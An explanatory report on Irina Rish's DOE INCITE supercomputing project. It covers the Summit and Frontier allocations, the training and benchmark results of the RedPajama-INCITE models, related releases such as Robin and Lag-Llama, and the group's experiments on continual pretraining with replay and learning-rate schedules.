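# Irina Rish's INCITE project: open foundation models trained on the Summit supercomputer

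## The awards: who received computing time, how much and for what

In November 2022 the US Department of Energy awarded an international team 990,000 node-hours on Summit, then one of the fastest supercomputers in the world, to train artificial intelligence models and release them to the public. Irina Rish, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, led the team. Her co-investigators were Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open language models, and Jenia Jitsev of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, who also belongs to LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models. The award came through INCITE, the department's yearly competition for time on its largest machines, so the work is usually called the INCITE project. Rish later shared in two more awards, under other programmes and partly on another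 machine.

### Foundation models and scaling laws

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers describe its size by the number of parameters, so a 3B model has three billion. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the network's errors.

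The first stage, pretraining, requires the most computation. The network trains on a very large general dataset, and a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and it lets them use datasets of hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

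Bigger models trained on more data make fewer errors, and the improvement is regular enough for researchers to describe with a formula called a scaling law. A simple version is L = E + A/N^α, where L is the model's error, N is its number of parameters, E is the error that remains however large the model grows, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α were 0.3, a model with ten times the parameters would have about half as much of the removable error, A/N^α, since 10^0.3 is about 2. Dataset size and training compute can enter the formula in the same way.

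Researchers can estimate how a large model will perform before training it by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to the results. Research on these scaling laws needs a lot of computing even when no single model in the study is especially large, because it requires training the whole series and because a curve fitted over a narrow range of sizes predicts poorly outside that range.

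### Summit and the INCITE competition

IBM built Summit for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It ranked first on the TOP500 list of supercomputers from June 2018 to June 2020. Summit had 4,608 nodes, each a computer with two IBM processors and six Nvidia V100 graphics processing units (GPUs), a model introduced in 2017. GPUs carry out many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. Summit had 27,648 GPUs in total and a peak speed of 200 petaflops, or 200 million billion calculations a second.

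Memory limited AI work on Summit. Each node had six V100 GPUs with 16 gigabytes each, or 96 gigabytes in total. Training with the usual methods takes about 16 bytes per parameter, to store the parameter, the correction computed for it at each step and some running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 112 gigabytes before any training data goes in, more than a node's GPUs could hold. Anyone training even a medium-sized model on Summit had to split it across nodes or keep some of these values outside GPU memory.

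INCITE stands for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) runs it jointly with another Department of Energy facility, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Any researcher or organisation in the world may apply, so a professor in Montreal could lead a project on an American government machine. Winners receive computing time but no money for salaries.

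In its announcement of the 2023 round, OLCF describes a four-month review. Panels of international experts, one for each discipline, judge the science. The computing facilities separately check whether the team's code is ready and will run efficiently across a large part of the machine. An awards committee then decides based on both assessments. For 2023, the committee received 97 proposals, which together requested more than 102 million node-hours on four machines, and approved 56. These awards took up 60 percent of the available time. The 58 percent success rate seems high for a process that OLCF calls highly competitive, but the technical requirements presumably keep many teams from applying.

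### The 2023 award

INCITE's fact sheets for that round list the project under computer science as "Scalable Foundational Models for Transferable Generalist AI", with Rish as principal investigator and Biderman and Jitsev as co-investigators. The project received 990,000 node-hours, all on Summit, which was a large award for the round. A particle physics collaboration and a Stanford study of turbulent mixing each received 1,000,000 Summit node-hours, and most other Summit projects received considerably less. Some other teams also had time on Frontier, Summit's much faster successor.

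A node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. Each Summit node held six V100s, so the award of 990,000 node-hours came to 5.94 million V100-hours, the figure Biderman used when she announced the award on social media (Biderman, in *INCITE 2023 Award*). One V100 would have needed about 678 years to do the same work. The award was equivalent to using all 4,608 of Summit's nodes for about 215 hours, or nine days, which is about 2.5 percent of what Summit could have delivered in a year of uninterrupted operation. An allocation is the maximum a team may use, so a team can finish the year with time left over.

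The proposal involved more people than the three investigators. On her project page, *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*, Rish dates the original proposal to June 2022 and lists its collaborators as the Université de Montréal, Jülich, LAION, EleutherAI, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and IBM Research. The company Ontocord.ai, the DS3Lab at ETH Zurich and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models joined in 2023. In her announcement, Biderman thanks people who helped with the proposal, including Christoph Schuhmann and Mehdi Cherti of LAION, Guillermo Cecchi of IBM, Rio Yokota of the Tokyo Institute of Technology and Sergey Panitkin of Stability AI. Stability AI is missing from Rish's list, but the two accounts need not conflict, since Rish lists only institutions in the project.

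The team proposed to go beyond language models and train large multimodal networks, which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. These would use the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models. The team would measure how performance changes with model size, dataset size and computing, and study emergent behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in large models but not in small ones. It would then extend the models to more kinds of data and make them capable of continual learning, so they could learn from new data without being retrained from scratch. The first applications were to be in healthcare and brain imaging. Finally, the team would make the models publicly available.

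The project's overall goal was to move AI from "narrow" to "broad" while ensuring safety and alignment with human values, meaning that AI systems act as people intend. Safety is a condition on this goal, but none of the plan's steps is safety research. Rish's announcement of 14 November 2022, *Our international collaboration won the DOE INCITE award* (2022), lists the same steps in nearly the same words and adds that the project is a step towards the "democratization" of large multimodal models.

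Neither version of the plan contains numbers, and the team did not publicly commit to a model size, an amount of data or a benchmark score. That is normal for a summary of this length, but it means readers can check only whether a multimodal model came out, whether anyone fitted scaling laws and whether the brain-imaging work happened.

### SummitPLUS and the time on Frontier

The INCITE time on Summit ran out at the end of 2023. OLCF gave all projects on the machine until 18 December to finish their work and remove their data from its file system, which OLCF planned to destroy. Summit had reached the end of its planned five years and Frontier was already running, but OLCF negotiated a sixth year of support with IBM and Nvidia and set up a one-off programme, SummitPLUS, to allocate time for 2024.

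SummitPLUS was open to universities, government laboratories, federal agencies and companies, and OLCF especially encouraged proposals in AI and machine learning. The review was much quicker than INCITE's. Bronson Messer, OLCF's director of science, told HPCwire (2024), a news site for the supercomputing industry, that his staff had gone through close to 200 proposals in about four weeks. They chose 108. HPCwire's list of winners includes project CSC565, "Large-Scale Multimodal AI Foundation Models", led by Rish. It also includes foundation-model projects for agriculture, for chemistry and materials, and for experiments at an X-ray laser.

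OLCF did not release the size of each award, but Messer said the smallest was 20,000 node-hours, the average about 175,000 and the largest 300,000, which went to a fusion company. CSC565 therefore received at most three-tenths of the INCITE award. If its allocation was average, it had about 1.05 million V100-hours. The average is consistent with the programme's total, since 108 projects at 175,000 node-hours make 18.9 million, and OLCF's *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (2024) gives the time awarded, from January to October, as just over 19 million hours.

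Messer explained that OLCF had left Summit out of all its regular allocation programmes for 2024. Models that the team trained on Summit that year therefore could not have used INCITE time and probably used SummitPLUS time instead. Those trained there in 2023 could have used INCITE time.

The time on Frontier came from a different Department of Energy (DOE) competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after the department's office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research. Among the 2024–25 awards, DOE Office of Science's *2024 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Award* lists 710,000 node-hours on Frontier for "Continually-Learning Foundation Models for Scientific Imaging". The principal investigator is Jens Glaser of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who also had his own SummitPLUS project on drug discovery. Rish is the only co-investigator.

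Glaser and Rish proposed to train vision models on a wide range of images, then refine them on data from neutron diffraction (which reveals the structure of crystals and proteins) and MRI scans of the brain. The models were to keep learning from new data without losing what they had already learned, and to be available to the public. Continual learning and brain imaging were also aims of the INCITE project, but this plan did not include work on language.

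The two allocations are hard to compare because a node-hour on Frontier provides more computing than a node-hour on Summit. OLCF's management put Frontier at nearly ten times Summit's power, and it has about twice as many nodes, so each node is around five times as fast. That ratio applies to the high-precision arithmetic used in physics simulations. In the lower precision used for AI training, each node's theoretical advantage is closer to two times. Even at that ratio, 710,000 node-hours on Frontier equal about 1.4 million on Summit, so the ALCC award probably provided more usable computing, although it has had far less attention.

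The INCITE allocation was for Summit alone. Rish's project page also lists Summit and rounds the award to 5.9 million V100-hours. Work from 2024 or 2025 that credits Frontier must therefore have used another allocation, probably the ALCC award. An acknowledgement that put "ALCC 2024" under the INCITE project's title would be combining two awards with different titles, leaders and plans. The official INCITE title has "Foundational" and "Transferable", while Rish's page has "Foundation" and "Transferrable".

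DOE Office of Science's *2025 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Award*, which covers the next round of ALCC awards, lists none of Rish, Biderman, Jitsev and Glaser as investigators, although that round included several other foundation-model projects. It does not show whether the team won more time from INCITE itself for 2024, 2025 or 2026. INCITE continued to support open AI research. For 2024, it awarded Abhinav Bhatele of the University of Maryland 600,000 Frontier node-hours, plus smaller amounts on two Argonne machines, to train new neural network designs and make them openly available (INCITE, 2024).

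Summit was not extended for a seventh year. By early 2024, its GPUs had been running at full load for five and a half years and parts were failing every day. Messer thought another extension would take "a minor miracle". OLCF shut the machine down on 15 November 2024, two years and a day after Rish announced the award.

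## The released models and their benchmark results

Within six months of the award's announcement, Rish's group and its partners had trained and released their first language models on Summit, RedPajama-INCITE-3B and a preview of RedPajama-INCITE-7B. They finished the 7B model a month later. The partners were Ontocord.ai, ETH Zurich, Stanford, EleutherAI and Together, a company that sells computing for AI. The lab lists several other models under the project, for images, time series and Hindi, but the evidence linking those to Summit is much weaker.

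### The RedPajama dataset

In February 2023 Meta published LLaMA, a family of language models that performed unusually well for their size. The licence ruled out commercial use, and Meta described the training data but did not release it. Many projects were already building on LLaMA, which the software developer Simon Willison (2023) took as a sign of clear demand for an openly licensed alternative. Together and its partners set out to build one, starting with the training data.

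Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RedPajama* how they rebuilt the dataset from Meta's descriptions, which gave each source about a paragraph. Their version has about 1.2 trillion tokens, 87 percent of them from web pages. Common Crawl, a public web archive, supplied 878 billion tokens, and C4, a filtered version of the same archive, supplied 175 billion. Code from GitHub added 59 billion, and the other 98 billion came from scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites.

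The team had to guess wherever Meta's description had gaps. Meta did not name the five Common Crawl snapshots it had used, so the team took one from each year from 2019 to 2023. Meta had also filtered the pages with a classifier that selected text resembling the pages Wikipedia cites, but it gave no details. The team trained its own classifier on 300,000 cited pages and set the cut-off to keep about as much text as Meta had. The two datasets are close in size, but nobody outside Meta can tell how similar their contents are.

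### Training on V100s

The team compiled PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, from scratch because no recent prebuilt version would run on Summit's IBM processors, which use a different instruction set from Intel's. In early 2023, Quentin Anthony, a member of both EleutherAI and the INCITE team, adapted EleutherAI's training code, GPT-NeoX, to run on Summit.

The GPUs caused a harder problem. Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. Newer GPUs offer a 16-bit format called bf16, which covers numbers up to about 10^38, but the V100 has only the older fp16, which stops at 65,504 and cannot represent positive numbers below about 6 × 10^-8. Many of the corrections computed during training are smaller than that and would become zero. The team therefore used loss scaling, in which the software multiplies the model's error by a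 large constant, which enlarges the corrections by the same factor, and then divides the corrections by that constant before applying them. The team also had to use a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step) than Meta had. The team's rate was 1.6 × 10^-4 for the 3B model and 1.2 × 10^-4 for the 7B.

V100s can compute with 32-bit numbers, but at about an eighth of their peak speed, so fp16 was the only practical choice for a run of this length. Together's June 2023 announcement, *RedPajama 7B now available, instruct model outperforms all open 7B models*, is therefore not quite right to call fp16 the highest precision possible on V100s.

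Neither model would fit on one GPU during training, so the team split each in two ways. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs, and tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside a layer. The 7B model had 12 pipeline stages, each split across two GPUs, so one copy used 24 GPUs, or four nodes. The 3B model had six stages, so one copy used two nodes. The 7B run used 512 nodes and the 3B run used 256, so each run trained 128 copies in parallel on different text and combined their weight updates.

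Weber and colleagues could not usefully add more nodes. Each training step already used 4 million tokens, or about 31,000 per copy of the model. More copies would have required more tokens per step, and the model would then have learned less from each token. The connections between Summit's nodes were also slow, and other projects needed the machine.

The 7B model trained on 1.001 trillion tokens, or about 250,000 steps, and the 3B model trained on 800 billion tokens. The *Projects* page of Rish's CERC-AAI Lab gives 1 trillion for both, but the paper and Together's announcement, *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023), give 800 billion for the 3B model. Together explains that the model had "stabilized" by that point.

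### Base models and tuned versions

The Summit runs produced only the base models. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and developers usually train it further on examples of questions and good answers before the public uses it. CERC-AAI Lab describes this further training as external work, so the Summit award covered only the pretraining.

Together released two tuned versions of each model. It tuned the chat versions on two open collections of conversations, Dolly 2.0 and Open Assistant. It tuned the 7B instruction version on a large set of language tasks from two public collections, P3 and Natural Instructions, to make it better at following a few examples in a prompt. Some of these tasks resembled the benchmark that Together planned to report, so it removed 137 of the 1,069 tasks, along with any example that shared ten words in a row with a test question. All the versions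 have a licence that permits commercial use. Together also published ten snapshots of the 7B model from different points in its training.

### How the 3B model compared

The paper reports results on two sets of tests. The score on Stanford's HELM is an average over 16 tasks, in which the model usually sees a few worked examples first. The second set is a small group of tests the team chose from EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness and ran without worked examples. The scores below are percentages.

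On HELM, the 3B base model scored 40.6, against 37.7 for Pythia-2.8B and 35.7 for GPT-Neo, both earlier EleutherAI models. On four harness tasks, it averaged 66.6, against 64.5 and 62.0. CERC-AAI Lab concludes that it "has been the best performing 3-billion parameter model since the time of release". The tables show only that it beat two older models of its size in May 2023, and they include no later models. Pythia had trained on 300 billion tokens and GPT-Neo on 420 billion, and Together attributed the 3B model's lead to longer training.

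The lab adds that the tuned 3B model was competitive with LLaMA-7B. The 3B model's instruction version scored 45.3 on HELM, while LLaMA-7B scored 46.5 in Together's May table and 47.2 in the 2024 paper. That is a good result for a model less than half the size, although the comparison is between a tuned model and an untuned one.

### How the 7B model compared

The paper compares the two 7B versions with nine other models, most of about the same size, including Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and MPT from the company MosaicML.

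| Model | HELM average (16 tasks) | Harness average (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B-Instruct | 49.2 | 68.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 47.2 | 68.8 |
| MPT-7B | 44.4 | 71.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 44.1 | 71.6 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B-Base | 43.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-J | 41.7 | 65.3 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 40.7 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-7B | 40.0 | 63.9 |
| Dolly v2 | 39.6 | 65.6 |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 39.3 | 72.0 |
| StableLM-Alpha-7B | 28.8 | 52.6 |

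CERC-AAI Lab describes the tuned 7B model as the best of its size when it was released. It was on HELM, but on the harness the instruction version ranked sixth of the eleven models, slightly below its base model.

The HELM lead of RedPajama's instruction version over LLaMA comes from two of the 16 tasks, both from the MS MARCO dataset, which test how well a model ranks passages by relevance to a search query. The instruction version scored 39.1 and 70.9 on them, while LLaMA scored 25.2 and 48.2. On the other 14 tasks, LLaMA averages 48.7 and the instruction version 48.3. Without the MS MARCO tasks, it still leads Falcon and MPT, so "among the best open 7B models for prompts with worked examples" would have been a fair description.

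The base model is the better test of what the team achieved on Summit, and on HELM it scored 4.1 points below LLaMA and 1.0 below Falcon. It ties LLaMA on the harness averages only because LLaMA has an oddly low score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. LLaMA gets 52.5 there, while the weaker Pythia gets 63.4. A measurement fault seems likely, since Together mentions trouble running another harness task on LLaMA. Without ARC-Easy, LLaMA averages 71.1 and the RedPajama base model 68.8.

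### Why the 7B model fell behind

Weber and colleagues found that the base model lagged only on tasks scored by log-probabilities. In these, the model doesn't write an answer; the evaluator checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones. HELM has four such tasks. On the 12 others, the base model averages 43.6 in the paper's table and Falcon 43.7, which supports this finding. LLaMA averages 45.8 on the same 12, so the base model trailed it on both kinds of task, but by much more on the four.

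The RedPajama paper offers two hypotheses for the 7B base model's weaker results: training in fp16, which kept the learning rate low, and the guesswork involved in rebuilding Meta's dataset. The researchers did not train a second 7B model at higher precision to separate the two. MPT-7B provides a rough check, since Together lists it among the models trained with RedPajama data and it scored higher than the RedPajama base model on both benchmarks. This is slight evidence against the data being the cause, but MPT's developers also mixed in other datasets and changed much else.

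These 2023 results dated quickly. Meta released Llama 2 in July of that year, a month after the final RedPajama 7B model, and the French company Mistral released a stronger 7B model in September. By 2024 Meta was training Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, fifteen times as many as were used to train the RedPajama 7B model. In June 2023 Together had planned a new run at higher precision, but the 2024 paper reports no full-sized successor, only test models of up to 1.6 billion parameters trained on newer H100 GPUs.

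The RedPajama datasets remained in use longer than the models. Developers used them in training OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as well as Apple's OpenELM and Snowflake's Arctic. Summit had no obvious role in producing the second version of the dataset, which has more than 100 trillion tokens of web text, although the paper that describes both versions credits the INCITE award by name.

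### Robin and the CHIRP benchmark

The lab also trained a set of 9B language models on Summit for experiments on continual pretraining. Its main multimodal work is Robin, a series of models that give text answers to questions about images. The Robin team joined existing vision models to existing language models with a small connecting network, which takes far less compute than training either part from scratch.

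In its notes to the first release, *Robin* (2023), AGI-Collective thanks Hessian-AI, a German research centre, for the use of 8 to 16 A100 GPUs over a few weeks, and says it ran preliminary experiments on Summit. The released models were therefore probably trained on Hessian-AI's GPUs. According to AGI-Collective, they used Mistral-7B and two other outside language models, not RedPajama-INCITE.

A later set of 20 Robin models combined five sizes of Pythia with four sizes of CLIP, a vision model. *CHIRP* (Roger, Humane and colleagues, 2025) used them to study how well benchmarks detect differences between models. On six standard benchmarks, a larger language model improved results slightly and a larger vision model made no discernible difference. The team then wrote 104 open-ended questions about generated images, also called CHIRP, and asked people to choose the better of two models' answers.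 People preferred the Robin model with the larger language model in 68.5 percent of comparisons and the one with the larger vision model in 61.3 percent.

Roger and colleagues also suggest that an AI judge can replace human judges, but their evidence for this is weaker. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, agreed with the human choice in 69.3 percent of the comparisons between language model sizes. Corrected for chance, that agreement was only 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Roger and colleagues report training on mixed hardware, including nodes with four AMD MI250 accelerators, but do not name Summit. Frontier's nodes have four of the closely related MI250X, so some of the training may have run there.

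### Lag-Llama

Lag-Llama forecasts time series, such as electricity demand or air pollution. Its network design comes from LLaMA, but it uses none of LLaMA's parameters. For each point in a series, the model receives earlier values (the "lags", such as those from an hour, a day and a week before) and the date and time, and it predicts a probability distribution for the next value instead of a single number. For *Lag-Llama*, Rasul, Ashok and colleagues (2023) collected 27 open datasets and held some back for testing.

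The Lag-Llama paper compares the model with 13 other methods on seven datasets that the model had not seen. Each of the other methods was fitted to the dataset it was tested on. Without further training, Lag-Llama had an average rank of 6.7, behind five of the 13. After fine-tuning on each dataset, its average rank was 2.8, compared with 5.0 for the next best method. The fine-tuned model had the lowest error on only three of the seven datasets, so its lead in average rank came from doing fairly well on all of them.

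The paper acknowledges computing time from the Oak Ridge facility but does not name Summit. According to the paper, every model in it was trained on a single P100, an older GPU than Summit's, so the training behind these results was not done at Oak Ridge.

### Hi-NOLIN

Hi-NOLIN is a 9B model for Hindi and English from Nolano AI, a start-up that Rish co-founded. According to the news report *EleutherAI unveiled Hi-NOLIN, a pioneering open-source English-Hindi bilingual model*, the developers enlarged a 7B model to 9B, trained it on Summit and found that it outperformed Pythia-12B. Nolano AI's page for the model, *Hi-NOLIN-9B*, has no description or scores and doesn't name the machine used to train it.

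Nolano AI calls it the best 9B Hindi-English model, though very few models fit that description. The files date from November 2023. By December, the Indian company Sarvam had published OpenHathi, a 7B Hindi model with far more downloads in Hugging Face's listing *LLMs for 🇮🇳*.

### Work on alignment

The project's stated goal included alignment with human values, and the lab has a track for aligning vision-language models, though its summary is still "TBA". One of the two papers listed there began as a class project in early 2022, before the award. In the more substantial paper, *Towards Ethical Multimodal Systems*, Roger, Aïmeur and Rish (2023) tried to build a dataset for judging whether a model's answers about images are ethical.

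The researchers gave MAGMA, an existing open model, 218 images and 14 general questions, such as whether a picture was acceptable for a child. Volunteers, mostly computer science students, then used the messaging service Discord to vote on whether the answers were "ethical", "unethical" or "unclear". Five fixed questions at the start and end of each session helped the researchers spot careless or malicious voters. After dropping answers that most voters found unclear, they had 789 examples: 369 ethical, 386 unethical and 34 unclear. The labels for 322 of these came from a single vote each.

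The researchers then tested whether software could reproduce the votes. An existing classifier, given the question and answer but not the image, matched the majority vote 52 percent of the time. A small network they trained on both text and image reached 55 percent. Always answering "unethical" would have scored 49 percent on the full dataset, so neither classifier had learned much. Roger and colleagues took the first result as a sign that the image is necessary for the judgement, but their own network, which used the image, scored only three points higher. They describe the classifiers as preliminary, and the dataset is the more useful product. They thank the Oak Ridge facility in the paper but do not name Summit.

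### Healthcare and brain imaging

The 2022 plan named healthcare and brain imaging as the first applications, but CERC-AAI Lab lists no model for either. Lag-Llama comes closest, since Rasul and colleagues mention brain imaging as a possible use of forecasting, but they trained the model on data about energy, transport, economics, nature, air quality and cloud computing.

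## Experiments on continual pretraining and scaling

The project's most careful research concerns how to update a language model when new data arrives. The usual method is to train a new model from random parameters on the old and new data combined. Continual pretraining instead trains the existing model on the new data, which takes much less compute but tends to make the model worse at what it has already learned. Rish's group ran its first continual pretraining experiments on Summit in 2023 and later continued them on Frontier.

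### Why a finished model is hard to update

Much of the difficulty comes from the learning rate. Training usually opens with a short warmup, in which the rate rises in a straight line from zero to a maximum. It then falls slowly along a cosine curve:

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πp)

Here η is the learning rate and p is the fraction of the decline completed. At the start, p is 0, the cosine is 1 and the rate is at its maximum. Halfway through, the cosine is 0 and the rate is midway between its maximum and minimum. At the end, the cosine is −1 and the rate is at its minimum, usually a tenth of the maximum. Rish's group mostly used a maximum of 3 × 10^-4 and a minimum of 3 × 10^-5.

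Most openly released models finished training at a very low learning rate. If a developer continues training at that rate, the model learns the new data slowly. Raising the rate speeds up learning, but the larger updates to the model's weights overwrite what it learned from the old data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

In the group's recipe, the developer raises the learning rate to about its original maximum, which the group calls rewarming, and then lowers it again along a new cosine curve. Throughout, the developer mixes some of the old data into the new, which is called replay.

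### Rewarming without replay

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues tested the first two parts alone in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023). They took EleutherAI's Pythia-410M, already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile dataset, and trained it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a version of the RedPajama dataset with duplicates removed.

They judged the models by their loss on text held back from both datasets. The loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. When the loss rises by 0.1, that probability typically falls by about a tenth of its value.

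After 50 billion tokens, models with warmups of between 0 and 2 percent of the run had nearly the same loss, although skipping the warmup caused a brief spike at the start. The maximum learning rate mattered more than the length of the warmup. Gupta and colleagues tried maximums of 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10^-4, and each increase lowered the loss on SlimPajama and raised it on the Pile. A model kept at a constant learning rate did best for the first 100 billion tokens and then fell behind.

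All the rewarmed models finished with a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model trained on SlimPajama from scratch. The from-scratch model is a weak baseline, because the rewarmed models had already been trained on 300 billion tokens of similar text, and a developer retraining from scratch would use both datasets.

### Adding replay and a stronger baseline

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues added replay and trained the missing baseline in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), using models with 405 million and 9.6 billion parameters. The paper rounds the larger size to 10B, while CERC-AAI Lab lists the sizes as 410M and 9B.

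The team first trained every updated model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then on about 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or, at the smaller size only, about 200 billion tokens of German web text. It trained the baselines from scratch on the Pile and the new dataset combined. Replayed tokens replaced new ones to keep the amount of computing the same, so a run of 300 billion tokens with 5 percent replay had 285 billion new tokens and 15 billion old ones.

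The losses below are for the 405M model, which had a loss of 2.17 on the Pile before any update.

| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on the new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, then SlimPajama, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama, 50% replay | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.35 |
| Pile and SlimPajama together, from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
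| Pile, then German, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| Pile, then German, 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| Pile, then German, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Pile and German together, from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Training on German without replaying old data raised the loss on the Pile by 1.39, which means the model typically gave the right token only a quarter of the probability it had given before. Using 1 percent replay prevented about half of that rise, and 25 percent prevented almost 90 percent of it, with little harm to performance on German. Switching from one English dataset to another required much less replay.

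The 9.6B model gave similar results on the English datasets. With 5 percent replay, its average loss was 1.89, compared with 1.87 for full retraining. The smaller model had the same 0.02 gap. Across 13 benchmark scores, the 9.6B model with replay averaged 47.7 percent and the retrained model averaged 48.0 percent.

Despite that near-tie, the models differed widely on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The updated model scored 28.8 percent and the retrained model 37.8, where guessing gives 25. On the other 12 scores, the updated model was slightly ahead, averaging 49.3 against 48.9. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their limited training data caused the MMLU gap, but the retrained model had processed the same 600 billion tokens in total. They trained each model only once, so chance could also have contributed. "Matches full retraining" is a fair description of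 the losses and most of the benchmarks, but not of MMLU.

The evidence on German is narrower because the small models scored close to chance on every German benchmark except HellaSwag. On that benchmark, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending, the updated model scored 31.0 percent and the retrained one 30.5. The team did not check the German test text for overlap with the training text.

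These comparisons took a lot of compute because they required several large models that differed in only one respect. The five 9.6B models were trained on a total of 1.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so training all five took about 2.5 times as much compute as training RedPajama-INCITE-7B.

### What continual pretraining saves

Suppose a developer receives three datasets of 300 billion tokens, a year apart, and wants an up-to-date model each year. Retraining from scratch requires training on 300 billion tokens the first year, 600 billion the second and 900 billion the third, or 1,800 billion in total. Continual pretraining uses 300 billion a year, or 900 billion in total, not counting replayed data.

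Replay does not add to the total if old tokens replace new ones, as they did in the 2024 experiments. If the developer wants to train the model on every new token and have old data make up a quarter of each update, the second and third years require 400 billion tokens each, for a total of 1,100 billion. Continual pretraining saves more tokens as the number of updates grows. With ten datasets of equal size, retraining every time requires 5.5 times as many tokens as continual pretraining without extra tokens for replay.

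A developer who needed no model until the third year could train once on everything for 900 billion tokens, so continual pretraining saves compute only if usable models are needed before then. The saving also depends on the recipe working repeatedly, and Ibrahim and colleagues mostly tested a single update. When they trained a model on SlimPajama one source at a time, such as web pages or code, the results were poor, and they advise mixing the sources within each update.

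### Learning-rate schedules without rewarming

Rewarming the learning rate itself causes some of the forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues rewarmed a model that had trained on the Pile and then gave it more of the Pile. Its loss on the Pile still rose by as much as 0.1, and the model was slow to recover. The rise was 0.35 when they switched to SlimPajama at the same maximum learning rate.

They therefore tried what they call infinite schedules. The learning rate warms up once, falls to a moderate constant value and stays there as long as new data arrives. To release a model, the developer trains a copy while quickly lowering the rate to its minimum. The next update starts from the version saved before that final drop, so it needs no rewarming. Unlike a cosine schedule, an infinite schedule also doesn't require the developer to decide in advance how long training will last. In the 2024 tests,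 a 405M model trained this way on three 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama did about as well as one trained with repeated cosine schedules. This was an easy test, though, because all three portions came from the same dataset.

*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) reports a harder experiment, run by researchers from Mila and Concordia University on Frontier with time from the ALCC award. They trained a 570M model in stages on 100 billion tokens each of English web text, code and German. After the code stage, without replay, the model trained with the best infinite learning-rate schedule averaged 40.1 percent on seven English benchmarks, compared with 38.6 percent for repeated cosine. When replayed data made up half of each batch, the scores were 46.8 and 46.4 percent.

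The second difference is too small to be strong evidence for either method. The best infinite schedule beat repeated cosine on four of the seven tests and lost on the other three. Its largest gain was on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. After the German stage, both methods scored 28.1 percent on German benchmarks. Infinite schedules also gave a slightly higher loss on the newest data in some settings, and the researchers had to search for a good constant learning rate.

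Their image experiments give better support. They trained a model on photographs of objects, then on scenes, then on satellite images, with a small amount of replay. Afterwards it classified 57.5 percent of the object photographs correctly, against 54.4 percent with repeated cosine. Without replay, the figures fell to 36.4 and 33.4 percent. Replay prevented far more forgetting than the change of schedule did.

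### Replay with gradient alignment

Another group that included Mila and IBM researchers also used the ALCC time on Frontier to look for a way to get more from replay. Their paper, *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj et al., 2025), starts from how a training step on one text changes the loss on another. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how the loss changes as each parameter changes, and a training step moves the parameters against it. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for an old and a new piece of text, a step of size β on the new text changes the loss on the old text by about −β(g₁ · g₂). Learning the new text therefore also helps with the old when g₁ · g₂ is positive, and causes forgetting when it is negative.

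Measuring and correcting these products during training would be expensive, so the group used Reptile, an older method that encourages gradients to align. Every 500 batches, the software compares the current parameters with those from 500 batches earlier and keeps only a tenth of the change:

θ_new = θ_old + 0.1(θ_current − θ_old)

This requires almost no extra computation. The mathematical argument that it aligns gradients assumes small training steps, and averaging parameters over time can help for other reasons, so better results do not prove that alignment caused them.

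The group trained models of 99M, 560M, 1B and 6B parameters on English, French and German, with 100 billion tokens of each. At every size, combining 50 percent replay with Reptile gave the least forgetting. This was still true when the group added Arabic and Japanese for the 1B model. On three English benchmarks, the 560M model with 25 percent replay and Reptile averaged 67.5 percent, compared with 66.4 for replay alone, 65.4 for Reptile alone and 67.3 for a model trained on all three languages together. The 1B model gained little on these tests.

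At 6B parameters, the model trained with 50% replay and Reptile scored 77.1, while the jointly trained model scored 72.6. Abbes and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest that learning the languages in order may have helped. Extra training may also explain the result, because replay was added on top of the new data, so 50% replay doubled the compute per new token. The benchmarks also don't test French or German, the languages the updates were meant to add.

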